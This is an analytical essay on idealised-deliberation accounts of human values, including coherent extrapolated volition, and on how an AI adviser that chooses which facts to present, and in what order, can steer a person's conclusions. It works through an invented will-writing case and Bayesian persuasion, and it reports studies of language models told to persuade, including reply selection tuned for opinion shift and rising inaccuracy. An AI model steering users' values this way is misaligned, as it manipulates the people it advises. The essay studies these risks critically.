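# Idealised deliberation tests of human values when an AI system informs or guides the deliberation

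## What an idealised deliberation test is, and the argument against it

An idealised deliberation test is a rule for working out what a person values. It counts something as her value if she would endorse it after reflecting with knowledge of the relevant facts, time to think, and no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers have discussed such rules since the nineteenth century, mostly as accounts of what is good for someone. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, took them up in the 2000s because nobody knows how to write a complete list of human values for a machine to follow. The older discussions simply assume that the person knows the relevant facts. An AI system can now supply those facts, lead the deliberation, or predict how it would end, and it is an open question whether passing the test then shows anything about the person.

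In an invented case, Ruth, who is sixty-eight and has sold a business, is deciding how much she owes in her will to people who will live long after her grandchildren are dead. Her first answer is "not much". She talks it over with an AI adviser over three weeks of evenings, and it gives her estimates of how many people may yet live. On the first evening it asks whether a child who falls ill from buried waste in three hundred years suffers any less than a child who falls ill today. She thinks not, and they go on from there. Everything the adviser tells her is true. It never hurries her, and it raises objections, some of which she finds hard. By the end she believes that distance in time makes no moral difference, and she leaves most of her estate to projects to benefit people whom nobody now alive will meet. When a friend questions her about it a month later, she stands by it and says she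 has never thought anything through so carefully.

Ruth's endorsement shows that she now holds the view. The test is meant to show more, namely that the view expresses her values without the influence of ignorance and haste, and she appears to have passed. But suppose that, with the same facts, the same three weeks and the same patience, the adviser had opened by asking whether people who will exist only if we act in a certain way can complain about how we acted. Ruth might reach the same view. If she reaches a different one and endorses it just as firmly, then her original endorsement depended partly on her and partly on the order of the questions, which she did not choose.

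### The family of tests

The usual argument for such a test starts from desires that rest on a mistake. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong that discusses the alignment proposals alongside the philosophical ones, gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. He wants the glass, but drinking it would do him no good, so perhaps his good lies in what he would want if he knew all the facts. This account needs a repair, because a man who wants to see a film has reason to look up the session times, while his fully informed double, who already knows them, has no wish to. The common repair is to treat the double as an adviser, so that what is good for me is what a fully informed version of me would want for me as I am.

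The post traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered equating a man's future good with what he would desire now if he foresaw every consequence of every course open to him. John Rawls (1971) described the plan a person would choose after careful reflection, given the relevant facts and a sense of what living out each plan would be like. John Harsanyi (1982) also required a state of mind that favours rational choice, and Peter Railton (1986) required the person to be "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. Richard Brandt and David Lewis also gave full-information accounts. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Lewis tied value to what people would desire to desire once they had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Several of these accounts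 stress vividness, and how vivid a fact becomes depends a good deal on how someone presents it.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, is instead a test of what is right. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but otherwise normal. An act is right if such an observer would approve of it. The test doesn't depend on anything about Ruth in particular, so it would not settle what she values.

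Reflective equilibrium, which Rawls made famous, describes a procedure rather than an ideal person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with her considered judgments, those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the result. She looks for principles that fit those judgments, tests the principles against arguments and further cases, and revises whichever side seems weaker until the two agree. In the "wide" version she must weigh every principle she might plausibly adopt, along with the arguments for it, which Rawls doubted anyone could do. Philosophers disagree about how much weight her starting judgments should keep. Under the "narrow" version, which permits only minor changes to them, Ruth's move from "not much" to most of her estate would look like a failure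 of the method. On a more radical reading, a complete conversion is legitimate and she has done nothing wrong. Rawls's conditions on considered judgments exclude a judge who stands to gain from the outcome, but they don't cover anyone who chooses which cases the judge will look at, and in what order.

### Why alignment researchers wanted one

The best-known version in AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published by the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its running example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chose box A, but in another sense he wanted box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wanted in that sense his "volition". He proposes that a very powerful AI should start from the volition of humankind, meaning what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought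 faster", were closer to the people they want to be, and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from Arbital, a former online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, illustrates the agreement condition. Nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes might rule out turning people into paperclips but differ over pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone.

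One reason to use idealised deliberation instead of a list of values is that any list would be incomplete and would lock in the opinions of whoever wrote it. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They could have done better by telling it to pursue what they would want if they knew more, had considered more of the arguments, and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky also wanted a safeguard in case the programmers had made a mistake. If the extrapolation shows that people would reject the whole procedure, the system is to replace itself with something they would prefer, or shut down.

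In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky compared defining human values for an AI to writing a chess program. The programmer needs a definition of winning that a computer can check, because being told that the machine should make good moves is no help. A search can then approximate the rest. An idealised deliberation test looked like such a definition for human values. The AI builds a model that predicts what a person will do, and an accurate model predicts that he will drink the bleach. If the AI can separate his beliefs from his basic values inside the model, it can replace his beliefs with its own better ones and run the model again. The model then predicts that he will choose the water, even though nobody told the machine that bleach is bad.

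The idea also had a political attraction. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to settle it by experiment. The hope described on Arbital is that people who disagree about ethics could similarly agree on a procedure, and do so more easily before anyone has seen the answer.

The general name for the strategy is indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* proposes a less ambitious version. It warns against hoping for moral agreement across humanity and suggests that the people who train AI systems work towards reflective equilibrium one by one, so that each system matches a more coherent version of somebody's own morality. A related test serves as a rule for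 how AI systems may talk to people. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions.

### The parts of the test

A little notation keeps the parts separate. Let *p* be the person as she is when she starts, with her present beliefs, temperament and commitments. *E* is the information that the test requires her to have. The route, *r*, is one particular way of meeting the test's conditions, including which facts come first, how someone words them, and who asks the questions. The verdict, *V*, is what she endorses at the end. Then

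*V* = *D*(*p*, *E*, *r*)

where *D* stands for the deliberation itself, the process that takes a person, a body of information and a route and yields a conclusion.

Sidgwick's, Harsanyi's and Railton's definitions describe *p* and *E* in some detail and have no term for *r*. The omission is harmless if the route makes no difference. Call the set of admissible routes *R*; these are all the routes that satisfy the test's conditions. (A route on which the adviser lies to Ruth is not in *R*. Both of the opening questions above are.) The test has the property of invariance if

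*D*(*p*, *E*, *r*) = *D*(*p*, *E*, *r*′) for every *r* and *r*′ in *R*.

Whoever picks the route has some power over the verdict unless invariance holds. Suppose *R* contains twelve routes, of which nine take Ruth to the large bequest and three take her back to "not much". An adviser that picks a route at random will send her to the large bequest three times in four, and the choice is merely arbitrary. An adviser biased towards large bequests, whether because its owner profits from them or because of some accident of training, can pick one of the nine every time without breaking any rule of the test, and Ruth will still have had the facts and the time. Over a thousand people exactly like Ruth, the random adviser would produce about 750 large bequests and the biased one 1,000.

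Yudkowsky uses "spread" for a related idea, the degree to which someone's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or random, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Where spread is large, his proposed system would leave the options open and wait for people to decide. That suits a system that only forecasts what people would want, but an adviser in the middle of a conversation can't just wait, because it has to choose what to ask next.

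Somebody must also choose *D*, including whether the deliberation is solitary or social, whether it lasts a week or a lifetime, and whether it involves changes to the person's own mind. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points, and later critics of idealised values have doubted that anything apart from our own choice makes one procedure the right one. Unlike changing *D*, however, changing *r* may change the answer without changing the test.

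### What a verdict is supposed to do

People who accept such a test can interpret it in two ways. On the constitutive reading, the verdict makes something the person's value, so the verdict cannot be wrong if the conditions held. On the evidential reading, the person has values that do not depend on the verdict, and the verdict is evidence of them, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature.

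*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* draws nearly this distinction between the philosophers and the AI researchers. On its account, the philosophers were mostly trying to define what it is for something to be good for someone, and a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. The alignment proposal is a technique by which an AI could learn what is good for someone with reasonable accuracy, and a technique can still be useful if it fails in a few cases. A commenter under the post disputed the requirement on definitions, arguing that a good theory of heaps should be vague about heaps, and a theory of value may have to be vague about value. The distinction is also not perfectly clean, since Arbital pairs the engineering proposal with the constitutive claim that rightness just is what the speaker's extrapolated volition picks out.

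Route-dependence causes a different problem under each reading. Suppose Ruth's two possible conversations end in opposite verdicts. On the evidential reading, at least one verdict misreports her values, and the problem is to find out which. On the constitutive reading, either her values are indeterminate on this point or they depend on which conversation she happened to have, in which case whoever arranged the conversation helped to make them. Invariance would remove the difficulty on the constitutive reading. On the evidential reading, it would be reassuring but would not prove the verdict correct, because a consistent method can still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

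### Assisted and simulated deliberation

An AI system can take part in the test in two ways. In assisted deliberation, a real person reflects, and the system informs, questions or advises her, as in Ruth's case. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, named this as a research direction and defined it as helping people to reflect on information and reach decisions that they "reflectively endorse". The hope was that better human deliberation would improve the feedback on which many safety methods depend.

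Work on democracy has since produced proposals with the same structure. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes "AI Reflectors", systems meant to draw out people's informed and well-considered judgments, which take other people's interests into account, as an input to collective decisions. The systems are meant to support a person's internal deliberation without persuading anyone, though the paper acknowledges that this feature still needs a great deal of testing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tests whether AI-guided reflection before a discussion among people improves the discussion. It also argues for using a guide on the grounds that people who reflect without any structure tend to rehearse the case for what they already think. The structure a guide adds is part of *r* in the notation above.

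In simulated deliberation, the AI system predicts what a person would conclude if she reflected, without her actually doing so. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of this kind. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the name guarantees nothing, since one could give it to a program that models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves. Because the system both chooses the route the deliberation takes and computes the result, its prediction errors can add to any bias in the route.

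One might check a simulated verdict by showing it to the person whose deliberation was simulated. Yudkowsky's measure of "distance" suggests how she would respond. At a short distance, she agrees as soon as someone explains the verdict to her. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it became obvious. At a long distance, she finds it incomprehensible. Checking any verdict beyond the easy ones therefore requires a course of education and argument. If an AI system provides that course, the check is itself an assisted deliberation, with its own route to a conclusion.

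### The argument

The case against relying on the test runs as follows.

1. A verdict carries authority only if it does not depend on arbitrary or interested choices of route, or if someone has vetted those choices.
2. Human verdicts do depend on the route.
3. An AI system that informs or guides the deliberation chooses the route, and may choose it in a consistent direction.
4. The deliberator's endorsement cannot vet the choice, because the choice influences the endorsement.
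5. Other people cannot vet it without relying on similar systems.
6. No uninfluenced record of the person's values remains for comparison.

So passing the test does not by itself show that the verdict is the person's own.

The words "by itself" limit the conclusion. Ruth's view about future people may be entirely her own, and it may also be correct, but the claim is that her passing the test doesn't assure us of this. Under premise 1, a verdict can have authority either because it is independent of the route or because its route has been vetted. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to rule out independence. The last three premises rule out vetting by Ruth herself, by other people, and by comparison with what she valued before. The argument therefore assumes that this list is complete. A proof about the adviser's design might seem to be another option, but if people need an AI system to check the proof,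 premise 5 already covers it.

Premises 1 and 2 are not specific to AI. Teachers and priests also decide which question to raise first, but premise 1 does not count against them, because a colleague or a parent who knows the subject can check whether the order is slanted. Premise 2 is a claim about human psychology. Yudkowsky assumed something close to it for hard questions. He expected that if Fred spent years learning enough to write the code for a friendly AI, versions of Fred from different branches of history would write different code.

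The third premise contains a weaker claim, that a guide cannot avoid choosing because some question has to come first, and a stronger one, that the choices may all lean the same way, as in the toy example. That could happen by accident or because somebody wants it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) points out that once a deliberative process steers a powerful AI system, people have a strong incentive to manipulate the process. It distinguishes attacks that destroy the legitimacy of the result from "biasing manipulation", which pushes the result towards somebody's interest while the process looks as legitimate as before. A related problem is that what people come to think will depend partly on what the AI system does. Arbital gives this as a reason not to have an AI predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and adopt that as the goal.

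Premise 4 concerns Ruth's sincere remark that she had never thought anything through so carefully. The remark came out of the same three weeks as her view of future people. In the notation, her approval of *r* is part of *V*. If the other route would have left her equally satisfied, her satisfaction is no reason to trust one route over the other.

Ruth's friend might try to do the vetting for her. To do it properly, the friend would have to know which questions the adviser could have asked but didn't, and judge whether the arguments it chose were fair. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* predicts that assisted deliberation will bring in arguments too complex for a person to discover alone, and in some cases too complex for her to reason through fully even once she has seen them. If Ruth needed help with those arguments, her friend will too, and the most likely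 helper is another AI system, perhaps the same model under a different name, which is the situation premise 5 describes.

The remaining comparison is with an earlier Ruth. Some philosophers already want something like this from reflective equilibrium. Catherine Elgin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, gives a person's initial commitments a presumption in their favour, because a set of beliefs can fit together only because it leaves out whatever counted against it. The initial commitments tie the result to something outside it. A will that Ruth drafted ten years ago, before she had ever consulted an AI system, could do the same for her, at least as a starting point for questions. If her grandchildren talk to AI systems from the time they can read, they will have no draft from before AI to compare with.

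## Full information, and what changes when an AI system selects it

Ruth's adviser told her nothing false, but a full-information test also requires her to know every fact that bears on her choice and to take each one in properly. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, her fully informed self must understand both her situation and the lives open to her, using imagination as well as intellect.

Brandt went furthest in turning the full-information test into something a living person could attempt. By "available" information he meant the accepted science of the person's own day, conclusions supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic, so she does not have to be omniscient. Information is "relevant" if thinking about it would change what she wants or does. Brandt also required that she be exposed to this information repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time.

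These limits help less than one might expect. Since relevance depends on effect, anyone who compiles the list for Ruth must first estimate which facts would move her. Someone must also decide how often to repeat each fact, how to make it vivid, and when to present it. If Ruth reads forty pages an evening, she will read 840 pages in three weeks. That is a small fraction of the available work on population forecasts, buried waste, the records of charities and the ethics of distant people, so someone must choose which pages she reads. Tarsney meant his semi-ideal conditions as a feasible standard, but they still require a person to have seen all available relevant information and had adequate time to deliberate.

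### The old objections

Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt's definition on the grounds that the same facts move people differently depending on how they are represented. Suppose leaking waste will give each person alive in 2300 a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it in any given year. In a world of eight billion people, it will kill about 8,000 people a year. Ruth may be unconcerned by the one-in-a-million risk but alarmed by 8,000 deaths, although each figure follows from the other. Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't settle which figure to use, because a good writer can make either vivid.

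Even if she is shown both, someone has to decide how much else to include, such as charts, interviews and comparisons with road deaths. Giving each side equal space doesn't settle this when people disagree about what the sides are. The objection is weaker when the representations share a scale, since someone who is comfortable with numbers can convert one figure into the other and notice that her reaction changed for no reason. It is stronger for a question such as what it would be like to live beside poisoned groundwater, because the resident's description can't be calculated from the engineer's.

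Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable". He objected to the requirement that the ideal adviser know what each possible life would be like. Reports may not convey this, so she may have to live the lives, or imagine them well enough to learn the same thing. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has known no other way of living. Someone who enters that life with memories of several others can't experience it as he does. Perhaps she should instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she must still weigh the lives from some standpoint, and it is hard to see why her state of mind just after the memories return should be the right one. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general claim that the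 limitations the account removes help make us capable of valuing things as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued against the idea that one person could survey all her possible lives from a single perspective. A person's good must connect with what she cares about, and full information might change her so much that her informed self no longer speaks for her. Rosati also argued that what a life is like from the inside depends on the character of the person living it. Someone restless enough to find a life at sea exciting would find forty years in one village unbearable, while someone suited to the village would have the opposite reaction. Nobody has both temperaments at once, and if the fully informed adviser has neither, it is unclear what she would use to judge the two lives.

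A defender can answer that people often compare lives they know very little about, and that full information is only an ideal to approximate. That seems reasonable, but anyone approximating it has to decide which lives to sample, whose testimony to trust, how long to spend on each, and which of the person's present traits to hold fixed. Ruth's adviser might describe a day in the life of a woman born in 2300, or it might describe Ruth's own grandson at forty, who could have used the money. Both descriptions would help inform her, and on either objection the ideal does not settle which one she should hear.

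People have always made such choices for one another, but until recently the choices were divided among people who mostly didn't consult each other. An author chose the examples in a book, a librarian or bookseller chose the books, and a friend chose which awkward point to raise. A single AI adviser can make all of these choices and base each one on what Ruth has just typed.

### A rational judge who hears no lies

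*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that selection can matter a great deal even when the supplier never lies and the listener reasons well.

In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers the two possible mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome, whatever it is.

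If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody, because innocence is more likely. If he runs an investigation that reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. His best design lies in between. It reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and it clears the other 4/7. When the judge sees a report of "guilty", she applies Bayes's rule:

P(guilty | report "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

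That just reaches her threshold, so she convicts. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and in the model she then sides with the prosecutor. Clearing a few more innocent defendants would give her a positive reason to convict the rest, and he would lose only a few convictions. For 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 are guilty, the numbers are as follows.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
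|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Reveals the truth | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The prosecutor's best design | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent. Telling her to be more suspicious wouldn't help, because she already takes into account that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The investigation does give her some information, since she can be certain that the 400 people she acquits are innocent. But she reaches the right verdict exactly as often as she would by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation.

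Bayes's rule guarantees only that the judge's beliefs average out to the 30% she started with. Here they do, with 600 cases at 50% and 400 at zero. The prosecutor controls how they spread around that average. The average also limits how often she can convict. If she convicts a share *c* of defendants and is at least 50% confident each time, then 0.5 × *c* can't exceed 0.3, so *c* is at most 60%. A higher standard of proof protects her, since requiring 90% confidence would lower the limit to a third, not far above the true rate of guilt.

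The effect depends on a pool of 600 defendants, 300 of them innocent, whom the judge cannot tell apart. If she had full information, her confidence in each defendant's guilt would be zero or one, and she would convict only the 300 who are guilty, regardless of what the prosecutor wanted. A full-information test can therefore look immune to a biased supplier, because the supplier has nothing left to select. But no real deliberator has full information, so someone has decided which cases remain pooled.

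Kamenica and Gentzkow also worked out when a sender can gain from this. He gains if the receiver would not already do what he wants, and if small changes in her beliefs would not change her action. Ruth begins in roughly that position, because her answer is "not much" and one more discouraging fact about future generations would not change it. An adviser that favours the large bequest therefore loses nothing when a line of inquiry turns out badly, and gains when one turns out well. Bringing the adviser's aims closer to hers does not always help, because in the model a closer match of preferences can reduce how much the sender communicates.

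Ruth is in some respects worse placed than the judge, because she doesn't know how her adviser's investigation was designed. The judge needs that knowledge about the prosecutor's investigation. If the judge took every report at face value, the prosecutor could get all 1,000 defendants convicted with a test that always comes out "guilty". Ruth's adviser, unlike the prosecutor, also has no legal duty to report everything it finds. The judge in the example hears only from the prosecutor. A defence lawyer with her own investigator might change the result, which is one reason for proposals to check one AI system with another.

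However, the 60% figure does not apply to Ruth. In a LessWrong post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist connects the model with fears about persuasive AI, but doubts that anyone could define the set of possible states of the world in most real cases. The model also differs from Ruth's case because the judge's values never change. She always wants just verdicts, and only her beliefs about the defendant change. The model therefore applies most directly to the factual parts of Ruth's deliberation, such as how many people will live and whether the projects she might fund work. It does not show whether an adviser can change her values in a similar way.

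### What selected information did to 77,000 people

A theorem about a perfectly rational judge does not establish how much selected information moves ordinary people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Across three experiments, participants talked with one of 19 language models about British political issues and rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after. In the treatment group, the researchers had told the model to argue for a position drawn from a politically balanced set of 707. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The treatment conversations lasted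 nine minutes on average, although participants could have left much earlier and still been paid.

The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. The most effective, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an argument to fit the listener's moral outlook, did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When instructed to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and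 42% of the original effect remained.

Other features of a fact-heavy answer, such as an air of expertise, may account for part of the 0.3 figure, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. Still, the association appeared under different prompts and training methods, and also when they asked participants how much they had learned.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. A model with web search rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under other instructions and 62% when the researchers told it to use information. With that instruction, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings they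 had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They estimated that the model would then make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate, its inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not rise. Across all conditions, after controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that additional false claims made a conversation more persuasive. A supplier limited to true information, as a test might require, might well have persuaded people about as much, provided it could find enough true claims to support one side.

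One of their training methods comes close to literally choosing a route for the listener. At every turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, then picked one. For open-source models, this raised the effect by 2.3 points from a base of 7.3. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method doesn't require the rejected replies to be false or the selected one to be misleading, but the listener sees only the selected one.

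The researchers told these models to persuade, so the results don't show that an ordinary adviser favours any side. The participants were also paid, and the paper expresses doubt that people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey. A policy opinion after nine minutes is also quite different from a will after three weeks. The results do show that an adviser that favours one side can use information to shift people's opinions, and that this works better than the tricks people usually worry about.

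The *Science* paper predicted that AI systems might out-persuade even elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI systems against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, as well as winners of a persuasion tournament and ordinary online workers. The AI systems were more persuasive. This extends the earlier result but does not independently replicate it, because Hackenburg led both studies. The typed format also probably favoured the AI systems, which can write faster than any debater.

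### What no supplier can provide

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) assumes that AI systems are unbiased and draw correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, but argues that for some choices the data do not exist.

His main examples are transformative choices, a term he takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Someone without children can't know what being a parent would be like until she is one, so she can't say how valuable it would be for her. Parenthood may also change what she values, so that she prefers a quiet evening at home to the parties she used to enjoy. The usual advice is to ask parents or read the studies on parenthood and life satisfaction. An AI system could apparently do this for her on an enormous scale.

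Villiger thinks an algorithm that predicts utilities would have a measurement problem. An algorithm that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend learns from records of who did, and its output is a probability, which means the same to everyone. Different people's utilities have no common zero or unit. Hearing that parenthood was worth 80 to somebody else is like hearing that it is 80 degrees outside without knowing the scale. The number could be converted if there were two fixed points on both scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit, but no such points seem to exist for utilities. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but they help only if people mean the same thing by the words and the steps between the ratings are equal.

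Bioethicists have proposed a more personal forecast, a "personalised patient preference predictor" that would combine an incapacitated patient's emails and posts with data about similar patients to estimate which treatment the patient would choose. If such a system can predict an unconscious patient's choice, it might also predict how a healthy woman would value parenthood. Villiger poses a dilemma for this use. If the system relies on how people like her valued being parents, the values belong to them. If it relies on her own record, such as how warmly she writes about the options she goes on to enjoy, the values are hers but don't concern parenthood, which she has never experienced. A "digital twin" that simulates her as a mother doesn't escape the problem, because it only imitates somebody who has had the experience, and she might learn more from a real mother who used to be like her.

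The dilemma has more force on the constitutive reading than on the evidential one. If forecasts based on similar people turned out right for nine women in ten, they would be decent evidence about the next woman, regardless of whose values they started from. Villiger anticipates something like this and grants, for the sake of argument, that the forecasts are accurate, including those about how her values will shift. He points out that she must still decide how to weigh her present preferences against the ones she would acquire, which is a normative question that more data will not answer.

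Ruth won't be alive when her bequest takes effect, so she isn't choosing an experience. But a version of the same question arises for her, because three weeks of conversation changed what she cares about. Her adviser could accurately describe what she valued in the first week and what she values now, but she couldn't learn from any description why her will should be based on the later values.

Something similar happens in what Villiger calls hard choices, where two options differ in kind and neither is better, although they are not exactly equal. His example is someone choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. Even with all the facts, this person has to commit to one, and creates a reason by doing so. An AI system can help by prompting the thought, or even by writing the sentence that the person adopts as their reason. Villiger finds this acceptable as long as the person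 recognises it as a reason and doesn't merely obey. Even then, other reasons were available, and the system wrote only one of them.

### Closer to full information than ever before

The natural reply is that nobody has ever had full information. Without an AI adviser, Ruth would have had a newspaper, a solicitor and whatever she remembered from school. With one, she can ask about anything at any hour and get an answer pitched at her level. If the ideal is full information, the reply goes, an AI system brings her closer to it than any of her ancestors came, so it is perverse to say that the test means less now than it did for them.

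This reply can draw on Villiger. AI systems can find options and outcomes that a person didn't know existed, and they can improve her estimates of how likely each outcome is. Someone wondering whether to try shellfish can learn within seconds that roughly 3% of people are allergic to it. The system will probably cite only a selection of the studies, but that is enough because she doesn't need to become an expert on allergies to decide. The reply seems right for choices like this, where the person knows what she wants and lacks only facts.

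It carries over to Ruth only if we assume, as Villiger openly does, that the biases of AI systems can be left aside and that users can judge roughly how accurate the systems' conclusions are. The argument against the idealised deliberation test disputes these assumptions. Deliberation can also go wrong without any bias. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who hears excellent reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Everything the person heard was true, and they knew more about nutrition than before.

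Learning more of the facts does not always bring a person closer to the verdict that all the facts would support. Suppose that twelve equally weighty facts bear on Ruth's choice, six for the large bequest and six against it, so that full information would leave her evenly balanced. On her own she learns four of them, two on each side, and is evenly balanced. With the adviser she learns nine, all six in favour and three against, and she is now further from the even balance that all twelve would produce. The judge gets no closer either, since she convicts 30 percentage points too few defendants with no investigation and 30 points too many with the prosecutor's investigation.

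If the adviser had picked its nine facts at random, the lean would usually have been small and would have shrunk as the number of facts grew. More information tends to help when whoever selects it doesn't tend to favour one verdict. Ruth's newspaper and solicitor didn't give her random samples either, but they probably leaned in different directions, and her friend had read a different newspaper. The reply therefore gives her a good reason to consult the adviser, especially about matters she can check, such as what a charity spent last year. But to treat her verdict as the one that full information would produce, she would also need to know how the adviser chose what to show her. The order in which it showed her the facts could also matter.

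## Path dependence and the choice among ways of deliberating

Deliberation is path dependent when the same person, given the same facts, reaches different verdicts by different routes. In the notation, *p* and *E* stay fixed, *r* changes, and *V* changes with it. Suppose that this time Ruth learns all twelve of the equally weighty facts, six for the large bequest and six against. Each fact is worth one point. She gives it full weight if it agrees with her current leaning or if she has no leaning yet. If it goes against her leaning, she gives it half weight, because she looks harder for flaws in it. When the six favourable facts come first, her score rises to 6, falls by half a point for each of the others, and finishes at 3 in favour. When the unfavourable facts come first, she finishes at 3 against. Alternating the two kinds doesn't remove the effect. If the series begins with a favourable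 fact, her score runs 1, ½, 1½, 1 and so on, and she again finishes at 3 in favour.

On factual questions, Ruth's half-weighting is the kind of error that the test is supposed to remove. A judge who applies Bayes's rule to a fixed body of evidence ends with the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in, so a belief that depends on the order reflects an error in reasoning. But some of what Ruth hears concerns what to care about, and it is harder to say how much weight that should get. If she has come to think that the suffering of distant people matters as much as her neighbours' does, she may reasonably find an appeal to family ties weaker than she would have on the first evening. Calling this a mistake requires a standard for deliberating well about values, and philosophers disagree about where such a standard could come from.

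### What makes some conditions ideal

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies treating one set of conditions as ideal. For judgments about the time of day, having an accurate clock is a good condition because it helps the judge get the time right. On the evidential reading of the test, a similar justification is available for values, at least in principle. On the constitutive reading, there is no fact about what Ruth values until the deliberation produces one, so we can't justify conditions such as calmness and vivid imagination by saying that they help her find the right answer.

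Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had himself been inclined towards the constitutive reading, pressed this difficulty in a 2021 essay. He considers whether some procedure is best regardless of what the person thinks of it, and takes full information to be the most promising candidate, because a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world. But full information doesn't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. If knowing some of the facts can't settle it, it is hard to see why knowing all of them would. One can add further conditions, such as empathy or a calm mood, but each brings in a value judgment by whoever adds it. Requiring calm, for example, conflicts with the view of many people that they see some things more clearly when they are angry.

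Alternatively, the person herself might choose the procedure. Ruth might trust three weeks of evening conversations more than a weekend of debate. Carlsmith objects that people are often as torn about how to reflect as about the question itself, and that their preference may depend on the weather or on what they read last. This option also leaves no way to correct her present opinions about method. Yet if her favourite method told her to disinherit her grandson, she might sensibly decide that the method was flawed.

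Defining the right procedure as the one a person would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because we would first need to know which procedure counts as ideal reflection. A committee that can't agree on a voting system has the same problem if it is told to vote on the question under the best system. Another option is to accept any procedure that people endorse after going through it, but far too many procedures would qualify. Carlsmith points out that anyone able to brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

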